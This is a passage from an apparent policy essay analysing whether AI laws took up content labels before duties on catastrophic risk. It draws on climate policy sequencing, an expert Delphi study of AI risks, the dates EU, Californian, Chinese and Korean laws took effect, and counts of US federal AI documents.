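Climate researchers have given a more exact account of how weak policies might lead to strong ones. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues asked how countries could reach a high carbon price when most could not introduce one immediately, first in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017) and then in a journal version, *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018). They argue that an early policy is useful if it changes the conditions that prevented a stricter one. They describe four kinds of barrier, which have rough counterparts in AI.

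| Barrier to a stricter policy | How an early climate policy can lower it | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Demand for clean technology makes it cheaper | Demand for safety tests makes them cheaper |
| Opposition from established industries | New industries gain a stake in stricter rules | Testing and auditing companies lobby for required audits |
| Weak institutions | An agency gains expertise and trust | Officials learn to interpret incident reports |
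| Places with laxer rules | Safeguards stop polluters from simply moving | States adopt matching duties |

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Overcoming barriers for climate policy* applies the idea to coal in Germany. The government would close a few gigawatts of coal capacity by regulation within a few years and tie the closures to an expansion of carbon pricing in the following decade. Without the expanded carbon pricing, the closures might not have a lasting effect on total emissions.

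A policy can become stricter only until it meets the next barrier, so it matters which barrier an early step removes. Cheaper tests will not lead to a strict duty if the obstacle is opposition from companies, as it seems to have been in New York. An early step can also make another barrier worse. For example, a costly rule in one state might drive developers away, which would make other states less willing to copy it.

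On this theory, the easiest first step is not always the best one. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) argues that early climate policy should focus on building groups that will support later policy, because established industries start out strong, with hardly any opponents. A requirement to label something or publish a document might be easy to adopt but do nothing to help later policy if it creates no such group and teaches officials nothing.

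Something like this has already happened in AI. Pymetrics, a company that sold hiring software, released a tool for checking such software for bias, then hired a political strategy firm to lobby for New York City's law requiring bias audits. The firm found seven cosponsors for the bill. This is the kind of commercial support that sequencing theory relies on, but a company with an interest in audits may prefer undemanding ones. Guha and colleagues report that Pymetrics had framed the questions in an audit of its own product.

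Content labels look like a poor first step toward duties on catastrophic risk. A tool that detects AI-generated pictures can't test whether a model would help an attacker, and companies that sell such tools gain nothing from stricter safety tests. Labels might lead to stricter labels, or an agency that enforced them well might earn the trust to take on harder duties. Incident reports and published safety frameworks are more directly connected to catastrophic-risk duties, since they concern the same models and dangers.

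Pahle and colleagues warn that an early policy may divert support from a better one or commit a country to an inefficient path that is hard to leave. They also warn against assuming that a first step caused a second just because it came earlier. Showing causation requires identifying the barrier, explaining how the early policy lowered it, and showing that a stricter policy followed as a result.

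Their theory doesn't require anyone to have planned the sequence. An unplanned sequence can still protect the public, but that doesn't answer the streetlight criticism, which is about why lawmakers passed over the harder duty.

### What the defense has to show

An invented example shows how much the value of starting with an easy duty depends on the later steps. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a certain danger is real. A strict rule would cost 4 and would avoid a harm of 10 if the danger is real, so adopting it now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2. Alternatively, the legislature could spend 0.2 on a reporting duty that reveals whether the danger is real, and adopt the strict rule only if it is. If the rule always arrived in time, this would be worth more, 0.6 × (10 − 4) − 0.2 = 3.4, because the legislature would never pay for a strict rule it didn't need.

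But the strict rule may arrive too late or not at all. If *s* is the chance that it arrives in time when needed, starting with the reporting duty is worth 3.6*s* − 0.2, which is more than 2 only if *s* is above about 61 percent. Defenders of starting with easy duties therefore have to show that harder duties tend to follow soon enough.

People who disagree about how likely the danger is will also disagree about how high *s* must be to justify the reporting duty. If the danger is only 30 percent likely, the strict rule is worth −1 today, and the reporting duty is worth having as long as *s* is above about 11 percent. Feasibility matters too. If an unprepared regulator could enforce the strict rule only half the time, adopting it now would be worth −1 even if the danger were 60 percent likely.

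Climate policy gives some reason to expect that harder steps will follow easy ones. *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) found a consistent pattern of countries moving toward carbon pricing. But the easy steps may not make the hard ones any smaller. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that if the United States began with subsidies, it would later need punitive policies about as large as if it had begun with punitive policies.

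Time is the greater difficulty for AI. The FBI and the federal standards agency began studying automated fingerprint matching in 1967, and the first relevant standard appeared in 1986. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government urgently wanted to identify travelers by their fingerprints and had decades of research to draw on, but it did not start collecting all ten prints at airports and visa offices until 2008. If each step took a government seven years, the first would use up most of Winter and Bullock's ten-year window.

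## The view that labels address the more urgent harms

Some people think content labels address the more urgent harms, although critics of AI law and those who defend easy duties as a first step mostly agree that labels are a minor measure. People already use AI to make sexual images of real people, imitate a relative or an employer in scams, and make lies look convincing. These harms have victims today, while experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. On this view, lawmakers turned to labels because deception was the more pressing problem, and the ease of requiring them was only an added benefit.

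One can accept what this argument says about harms without accepting what it says about labels.

### Who argues for present harms

One complaint is that talk of catastrophe takes up attention that AI's actual effects deserve. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) writes that safety concerns "completely hijacked" public and policy discussion of AI that September. The triggers were a security incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha counts at least one such episode a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Sinha argues that talk of rogue superintelligence and utopian hype both misdirect public concern.

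The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less natural allies of this view than they might seem. Their best-known essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, rejects the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species, but they don't use "normal" to mean unimportant, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) announced in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they were moving away from AI's present-day effects, which they used to write about under the title AI Snake Oil, to write about the medium-term future.

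They now take advanced AI even more seriously. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They plan regular tests of whether AI can carry out open-ended AI research, because many forecasts of explosive progress depend on that. But they disagree with those forecasts because they expect slow change in people and organizations to limit the speed of AI's effects more than the technology does. For example, AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them.

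This leads them to favor many defenses at once. Alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, is only one of them, and they consider resilience the most neglected. None of the four theses that sum up their outlook puts labels first or ranks present harms above future ones. Labels might add a little resilience by helping people recognize fakes, but so might having banks phone customers before moving large sums. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, defenses have to work even when people use models whose makers ignore the rules, which is a problem for watermarks because the maker has to add them.

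### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Sinha's complaint can be at least partly tested. Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to see whether describing AI as a threat to human existence makes people care less about the harm it does now. These descriptions made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms.

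That is good evidence against the idea that public concern is fixed, so that worrying about extinction makes people worry less about deepfakes. It is weaker evidence about policy discussions, which Sinha was also writing about, because legislatures have limited time and a survey experiment can't show how lawmakers divide it.

Still, the finding removes one reason for treating the two sets of harms as rivals, and California has passed laws on both.

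### What 272 experts ranked highest

If AI law follows priorities, it should somewhat match the priorities of specialists. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 kinds of AI risk. The study, part of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

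For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how much harm they thought it might cause in the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no further precautions against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

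The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity, along with loss of control, which the study defines as AI acting against human goals or values.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
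| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Loss of control | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |

At first sight, the results give the present-harms view a fair amount of support. False information comes within 0.05 points of the top score. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, 22.1 percent chose deliberate disinformation and 21.6 percent chose the loss of a shared sense of reality, the same share as chose dangerous capabilities. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 percent. Picking at random would have given each risk 12.5 percent.

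But "false information" in this study means errors that AI systems produce or spread inadvertently, such as a chatbot's wrong answer to a medical question. The chatbot's user already knows that the answer is AI-generated, so a label would add nothing. The study puts scams, impersonation and sexual imagery in a separate category, fraud and targeted manipulation, and deliberate disinformation in another. Neither category ranked in the top five for severity. False information's high rank therefore doesn't reflect the harms that people usually have in mind when they defend labels.

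The severity scale also gives too much weight to risks that are certain to do moderate harm. A risk certain to cause "substantial" harm, which for physical harm means 1 to 99 deaths, scores 3. A risk with a 50 percent chance of doing negligible harm and a 50 percent chance of killing more than a million people also scores 3, the average of 1 and 5, although its expected death toll is more than half a million. This may be why loss of control ranks below false information on average severity but above it on the chance of catastrophe. Anyone using the study to set priorities should look at the chance of catastrophe as well as the average.

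In this study, a risk could qualify as a catastrophe through financial losses alone, without killing anyone. If a life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

The probabilities may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than other experts, and research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of a disaster that kills more than 800 million people by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. Both sets of numbers could be right, because 800 million deaths is a far higher threshold than a million.

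The experts also disagreed most about the worst outcomes, especially loss of control and dangerous capabilities, which have no past record to base estimates on. Some of those who commented on loss of control thought it implausible with current designs, while others thought it unlikely but potentially very fast. Catastrophic scenarios are in dispute, as some people say, but that doesn't mean lawmakers can put them aside. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, points out that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least that chance if nobody took further precautions. Even a tenth of their estimate for loss of control would be 1.7 percent.

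They also estimated that pragmatic measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and from loss of control by nearly half. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that catastrophic risks are too speculative to act on. However, the study did not specify the measures or examine which ones work. A legislature can use it to learn which dangers experts take seriously, but not to decide whether to require labels, audits or something else.

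### When the serious risk is the easy one

An article about the Delphi study by TechTarget, a technology news publisher, suggested that threats such as cyberattacks and weapons get quick attention because they fit into existing security institutions and officials can tell whose job it is to deal with them. Bias, job losses and concentration of power get attention later, it argued, because they have no single point of failure and it isn't obvious who should handle them. This is almost the reverse of what the debate often assumes, which is that present harms are easy to regulate and catastrophic ones are hard.

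TechTarget's main example is an executive order that set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to advanced AI models. The White House issued it amid reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, who took part in the study and whose company sells software for managing AI risks, told TechTarget that a perfectly secure model could still be the wrong tool for deciding which job applicants to hire.

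This is a streetlight argument on behalf of present harms, and it has some support. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found that federal AI documents pay more attention to system security and reliability than to most social and economic risks. It also found that finance gets relatively little attention for a sector that experts consider highly vulnerable. This counts against the view that the law reflects urgency, because fraud is one of the main present harms and finance is an obvious target. But the documents leave out general laws, including the laws against fraud that long predate AI.

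Cyberattacks are among the risks with the highest chance of catastrophe, and they are also doing serious damage now. When Saeri and colleagues tested their questionnaire, they had to raise the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion because some estimates already put the yearly damage from cybercrime above that. Those estimates cover all cybercrime, with or without AI. A duty to test models for hacking ability could reduce both the present harm and the future one, so even someone who cares only about today's victims has a reason to support it.

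### What urgency leaves open

How urgently lawmakers need to deal with a harm depends on how much they lose by waiting, which depends partly on how long a remedy takes to prepare. A harm that is happening now is therefore not always the one they need to deal with first.

Suppose that deepfakes do 10 units of harm a year and a labeling rule would prevent a tenth of it. A possible catastrophe six years from now carries an expected harm of 10 units, which a safety duty would prevent if the regulator has enough time to hire staff and develop tests. The legislature can pass one law now and the other in two years. Passing the safety law first would delay the labels by two years and allow 2 units of harm that they would have prevented. If the safety duty takes four years to prepare, it will be ready in time even if it passes second, so there is no reason to delay the labels. If it takes five years,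 passing the labeling law first would prevent those 2 units but make the safety duty too late to prevent the expected 10.

If labels worked better, the result would change again. A rule that prevented more than half the harm from deepfakes would save over 10 units in those two years, and it would be right to pass it first even though the safety duty would then come too late. The case for putting labels first therefore depends on both how much harm deepfakes do and how much of it labels prevent.

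That share probably varies widely from one harm to another. A label is most likely to work against an ordinary political fake, because the harm depends on viewers believing it. Fraud also depends on belief, but a swindler has every reason to use a tool that adds no label or to remove the label, and how easily he can do so is a technical question. Victims also have little opportunity to check a voice on the telephone. Other present harms that Saeri and colleagues mention, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, do not depend on whether people can recognize AI-generated content.

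A labeling law puts a duty on developers, but it also relies on viewers, because a label protects people only if viewers notice it, understand it and act on it. The Delphi experts rated users and the public as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, but gave them at most moderate responsibility for dealing with it. They placed most of the responsibility on governments and the developers of general-purpose models.

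Sexual deepfakes may be the clearest example of an urgent harm, but also the one that labels would do least to reduce. In early 2026, a scandal broke out over people using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress real people in photographs. Few viewers can have doubted that AI had made the pictures. The humiliation doesn't depend on anyone being fooled, so even a perfect label wouldn't prevent most of it.

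The TAKE IT DOWN Act does more for these victims, because it requires platforms to remove the images. It is also some of the best evidence for the present-harms view, since Congress responded to an urgent harm with a substantive duty rather than only requiring a label. But removal is also fairly easy to check, because the victim can see whether the image is still up, so the law doesn't show whether Congress acted because the harm was urgent or because compliance was easy to check.

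## What AI laws cover and when their duties took effect

If lawmakers first regulate what is technically easy, duties to label content should have taken effect before duties on catastrophic risk, and duties to publish information before duties to make AI systems safer. The dates when AI laws took effect are a rough check on both predictions. Outside China, they fit the first prediction poorly. They fit the second better, although the European Union requires more than disclosure.

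In the table, the planned date is the one in the law as lawmakers first passed it. The actual date is when companies had to start complying, or will have to.

| Duty | Planned date | Actual date | Main risk | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: labels on deepfakes | Jan. 10, 2023 | Jan. 10, 2023 | Deception | Disclosure |
| China: security assessments of public generative AI services | Aug. 15, 2023 | Aug. 15, 2023 | Harmful or politically unwelcome content | Substantive |
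| EU: eight banned practices | Feb. 2, 2025 | Feb. 2, 2025 | Manipulation, social scoring, biometric surveillance | Substantive |
| EU: most advanced general-purpose models | Aug. 2, 2025 | Aug. 2, 2025 (enforcement from Aug. 2, 2026) | Large-scale harm, including catastrophe | Both |
| China: visible and hidden labels on AI content | Sept. 1, 2025 | Sept. 1, 2025 | Deception | Disclosure |
| California: frontier models (SB 53) | Jan. 1, 2026 | Jan. 1, 2026 | Catastrophe | Mainly disclosure |
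| South Korea: labels | Jan. 22, 2026 | Jan. 22, 2026 | Deception | Disclosure |
| South Korea: safety of the largest models | Jan. 22, 2026 | Jan. 22, 2026 | Large-scale harm | Both |
| California: AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | Jan. 1, 2026 | Aug. 2, 2026 | Deception | Disclosure |
| EU: labels | Aug. 2, 2026 | Aug. 2, 2026 (Dec. 2, 2026 for hidden marks by systems already on sale) | Deception | Disclosure |
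| EU: ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | Not in the original Act | Dec. 2, 2026 | Sexual abuse | Substantive |
| EU: high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Aug. 2, 2026 | Dec. 2, 2027 | Unfair or unsafe decisions | Substantive |
| EU: high-risk AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots | Aug. 2, 2027 | Aug. 2, 2028 | Injury | Substantive |

The EU's original timetable is in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, and the amended one is in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

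Lawmakers gave companies extra time on four of these duties. Two are about labels and two are about "high-risk" systems, the EU's name for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, exam scoring and credit. None of the four is aimed at catastrophic risk.

### Labels did not always come first

The EU AI Act is the clearest counterexample to the first prediction. It required makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to start assessing and reducing systemic risks in August 2025, a year before it required anyone to label deepfakes. These risks include biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). ActuIA's *New Milestone for the AI Act* reported that about fifty companies had asked the EU to pause the law's rollout, but the duties on models began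 on schedule.

The year's head start matters less than it seems, though. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that the Commission could not investigate these companies, order them to fix anything or fine them until August 2, 2026. During that year, officials received information from companies and discussed how to improve their practices, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Act also gave companies until August 2027 to make models already on sale comply.

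Officials gained the power to punish violations of the duties on systemic risk and the duties on labels on the same day. So even if enforcement dates are the ones that matter, the timing doesn't fit the prediction that the technically easier duties, those on labels, would come first. The maximum fine is also the same for most companies, at 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

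California's labeling law, SB 942, was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, the same day as its frontier law, SB 53. In October 2025 the state delayed the labeling law to August 2, 2026, so the frontier law took effect seven months before it.

California adopted the two laws in the reverse order. Governor Newsom signed the labeling law on September 19, 2024, and vetoed the safety-testing bill, SB 1047, ten days later. He signed SB 53 in September 2025. A critic can fairly say that the state chose labels first and returned to catastrophic risk a year later with a milder bill.

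The labeling law also gave developers more than 22 months between signing and start, while the frontier law, SB 53, gave them only three. Building watermarks and detection tools into a product takes engineering work, while a company that already has a safety policy can publish it fairly quickly. Measured by what companies had to build, the labeling law was the harder of the two. SB 53 addresses a difficult risk, but mostly through a fairly easy duty. The usual view that labels are trivial and catastrophic risk is difficult judges the laws by the risks they address rather than by what they require companies to do.

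The EU gave companies with generative systems already on sale four more months to add machine-readable marks, so that they could adapt without disrupting the market. The Act requires these marks to be robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

South Korea adopted both kinds of duty in one law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label its output. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must also identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The government said it would hold off on fines for at least a year, so both duties are weakly enforced for now.

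China comes closest to what the critics predict. Its first deepfake rules required labels from January 2023, and broader rules in September 2025 added hidden marks in a file's metadata to the visible labels. Neither set targets catastrophic risk. But in August 2023 China also began requiring security assessments of generative AI services that could influence public opinion, a substantive and demanding duty. The assessments deal heavily with what a service tells its users, including about politics. A government that wants to control public speech has reason to require both labels and assessments, however difficult they are, so China's timetable is poor evidence that ease of checking determined the order.

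The timeline also leaves out every duty that never became law, so it doesn't include SB 1047 or the ban on unreasonably dangerous models that New York dropped from its RAISE Act. The dates can refute the claim that laws reach catastrophic risk last, but not the claim that lawmakers passed over stronger duties, which is closer to what most critics mean.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

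The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, set the longest delay in the table, at sixteen months. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify digital rules, and it entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

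The regulation's preamble gives several reasons for the delay. Official guidance and the technical standards explaining how to comply were late, and member countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much to be justified. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and described the postponement as a way to prevent legal uncertainty, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

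The late standards are consistent with a streetlight effect, because without an agreed way to show that hiring software is accurate and fair enough, neither the company nor an inspector can determine whether it complies. The missing authorities don't fit that explanation, since a country can fail to appoint an inspector for even the simplest duty. Cost is a third explanation. The official reasons therefore support a mixture of causes, though a legislature is unlikely to mention lobbying in its own preamble.

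The duties on advanced models had no finished standards either, but they began on time. Until a standard exists, the Act allows a company to demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice, and most of the relevant companies signed it. A company that follows neither a code nor a standard has to convince the Commission that it complies in some other way. This arrangement is practical when one office supervises a few developers and can talk to each of them. It would be much harder to manage for all the companies that make software for hiring, lending and grading exams, with authorities in 27 countries sharing the work. The number of companies may explain the order in which the duties took effect better than the difficulty of the risk does.

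The delay also changed before it became law. While the proposal was being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* described the delay as depending on whether standards and the bodies that assess compliance were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for the high-risk uses. The final regulation sets fixed dates instead, so the duties for those uses are supposed to start in December 2027 even if the standards are ready early or late again. This makes the delay look more like sequencing than an indefinite postponement, because companies know when the duties begin and the Commission is responsible for having guidance ready, although lawmakers have already moved the date once.

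Some effects of the delay will last beyond 2027. The Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules started, unless their design changes significantly. Under the original timetable, a system for ranking job applicants that first went on sale in October 2027 would have had to comply immediately. Under the new one, the company can keep selling the same design to private employers for years without complying, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption may matter less for AI than it would for elevators, because companies revise software often and a significant design change ends the exemption.

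Not every critic of the delay wanted stricter rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU "only bought (itself) more time" instead of fixing it. On that view, the problem is what the high-risk duties require, and better tools for checking compliance would not have prevented the delay.

The same regulation relaxed a duty that had already started. Since February 2025, companies that make or use AI had been required to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The lawmakers' stated reason was to reduce the burden on companies, especially small ones, but the change also moved the duty closer to paperwork and made it easier to check. An inspector can ask to see a training course but would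 have trouble measuring what the staff learned from it.

### How far the early duties go beyond publishing

The second prediction is about kinds of duty. The earliest duties under the EU AI Act required no publishing. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists eight practices that the law banned in February 2025, including social scoring, indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and using AI to read emotions in workplaces and schools.

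Obeying these bans costs most companies nothing, because they never wanted to do what the bans prohibit. But violations can be hard to detect. For example, a visitor to a call center can't see whether its software is rating the workers' moods. Several of the EU's first duties were therefore hard to check, which counts against the idea that lawmakers put off regulating whatever they can't easily observe.

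For catastrophic risk the picture is less clear. California's frontier law relies mainly on publishing and reporting, as do its relatives in other states. The EU asks for more. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out, a company with a model that poses systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
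- report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

Only the third of these is purely a disclosure duty. Mitigating a risk and securing a model both require the company to change what it does. But the article does not specify how small a risk must be before the company may release the model, or what makes security adequate. Those details come from the code of practice, the company's own assessment and its discussions with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

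Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model and test it, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. So it could set a limit for a particular model even though the Act sets no general limit. How often it can do this will depend on its staff. In a report cited by Lawfare, Pour Demain found the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

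None of the laws in the table sets a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model. For other harms, lawmakers have banned products outright. The newest example is the EU's ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, just over four months after the regulation was published.

The ban covers apps built to make such images. It also bars a company from selling any other system if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result of using it and the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. The European Union counts measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. The company must also correct misuse that people report. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 percent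 of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on advanced models.

Lawmakers could write much the same duty for biological weapons, barring a company from selling a model if its help with them is foreseeable and repeatable and the safeguards don't reliably stop it. The contrast with the image ban is some of the critics' better evidence. An inspector can check within minutes whether an image generator undresses people, but judging whether a model's answer would really help someone make a weapon takes specialists, and even they may be unsure. Ease of checking could therefore explain why only the image duty exists. But the image ban also had identifiable victims and a recent scandal behind it, and few companies would want to be seen opposing it. One case on each side isn't enough to separate these explanations.

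### What US federal documents mention

A table of major laws leaves out most of what governments write about AI. Hung and colleagues checked which of 24 risks appear in 684 US federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains.

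Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, scored each document from 1 to 3 on each risk. A score of 1 meant the risk was absent, 2 meant the document mentioned it in no more than a few sentences without specific measures, and 3 meant the document explained in detail what someone had to do about it, usually over at least a paragraph. The document had to address the risk itself, so one that only set up a committee did not count as addressing governance failure.

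| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures | Share of mentions with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 23.8% | 72 | 44.2% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 62 | 38.8% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 130 | 19.0% | 50 | 38.5% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
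| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
| False information | 91 | 13.3% | 25 | 27.5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 | 5.3% |
| Several AI systems interacting | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |

Some of the names are misleading. "Lack of transparency" means that people can't understand how an AI system reached a decision, so the 163 documents are not a count of labeling rules. "False information" means accidental errors, as it does in the Delphi study, so the risks that labels are meant to reduce are mostly under fraud and disinformation. An appendix to the study switches the definitions of fraud and of weapons and cyberattacks, so those two rows may be swapped. Swapping them would not change the comparison much.

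Federal documents mention fraud and disinformation only somewhat more often than dangerous capabilities or weapons, and between 40 and 62 documents contain detailed measures on each of the four. They mention harm that AI does on its own much less often than harm that people do with AI. About three times as many documents mention dangerous capabilities as mention AI pursuing its own goals. Very few mention interactions between AI systems, though these matter more as companies put agents to work together.

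That drop may occur because some risks are hard to observe. Hung and colleagues remark that the thinly covered risks outside economics and the environment tend to be conceptually or technically hard to monitor and manage. But the drop would also occur if officials found rogue AI implausible, as some experts in the Delphi study did, or wrote mostly about dangers that an existing agency already handled.

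The treatment of environmental harm counts against the streetlight explanation. A data center's electricity use is about as easy to measure as anything in AI, because the utility already meters it. Yet only 38 documents mention environmental harm, the same number that mention AI pursuing its own goals, and only two contain detailed measures. Something other than difficulty of measurement must be keeping it out of the other documents, perhaps politics or the belief that environmental law covers it.

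System security may be at the top of the table simply because Congress puts many AI provisions in defense acts, which naturally deal with protecting systems from attack. National security comes up in 415 of the documents, more than any other sector. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* found 147 documents in the archive that came from laws Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most were parts of the annual defense authorization acts. AI provisions tend to end up in these acts because Congress passes one every year.

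### How much the counts can bear

Enacted laws make up a small part of the federal total, so most of it must be other material, including bills that never passed and agency documents. Hung and colleagues count them all equally, so a narrow proposal has the same weight as a major executive order. They describe what they measured as attention, which could increase without creating any new duties for companies, for example if legislators introduced ten bills about deepfakes in a year and passed none.

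A harm with a low count in AGORA may still be regulated, because AGORA leaves out most general laws, such as those against fraud. But no older body of law deals with an AI system pursuing its own goals, so a lack of coverage in AI documents is more worrying for that risk than for fraud.

A document with detailed measures can still be weak, because the scale measures how much the document describes. A long description of a voluntary program could score as high as a ban. The study therefore helps show which risks the law covers, but provides little information about which kinds of duty it uses. AGORA also has a category for compliance incentives, but the Emerging Technology Observatory left it out of its analysis of enacted laws because the documents rarely addressed it.

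The language model's mistakes matter most for the smallest counts. If it wrongly found a given risk in one of every hundred documents, it would produce about seven false mentions among the 684 documents. That would hardly change the count of 332 for system security, but it could account for most of the nine for interacting AI systems. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the underlying project, says the model tends to find too much coverage when a document uses the language of governance. The true counts for the least-mentioned risks may therefore be lower.

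There is limited evidence that the model's labels match those of human reviewers. The pilot compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. An older version of the results, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned that the model applied the "governance failure" label too inaccurately for its count to be used. That risk has the second-highest count in the federal study (267 documents), but it is best left out of any ranking.

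The project has also classified a wider set of more than 1,000 documents, as they stood on March 23, 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* says that a systematic check of the model's work is still under way. The pattern is much the same. System security, reliability, privacy and transparency are among the most covered risks, and interacting AI systems are among the least covered. But racing between developers or countries, which ranks fourth in the federal documents, is not among the top five in the wider set. Washington's concern with competition from China would explain that difference.

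However, most of the wider set also comes from the US government, so the two counts largely cover the same documents and their agreement is not independent evidence. Neither count can show whether laws in China, South Korea or the EU have the same gaps.

A smaller study, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), appears to contradict the federal study. Franklin personally scored 21 well-known laws, declarations and company policies on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for specific provisions with enforcement. Keeping AI aligned and under control was the best-covered of eight broad areas, averaging 1.04, and economic risks came last at 0.30. In the federal study, AI pursuing its own goals is one of the least-mentioned risks.

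Both can be right. Franklin chose prominent documents that bear on frontier AI, where one would expect to find provisions on losing control of it. The federal study includes everything from executive orders to a flood-forecasting bill that mentions machine learning as a research topic. Catastrophic risk looks neglected if every document counts equally, but much less so if the major ones get more weight. They should get more weight in judging the law, because a statute that binds every frontier developer has more effect than a hundred bills that die in committee.

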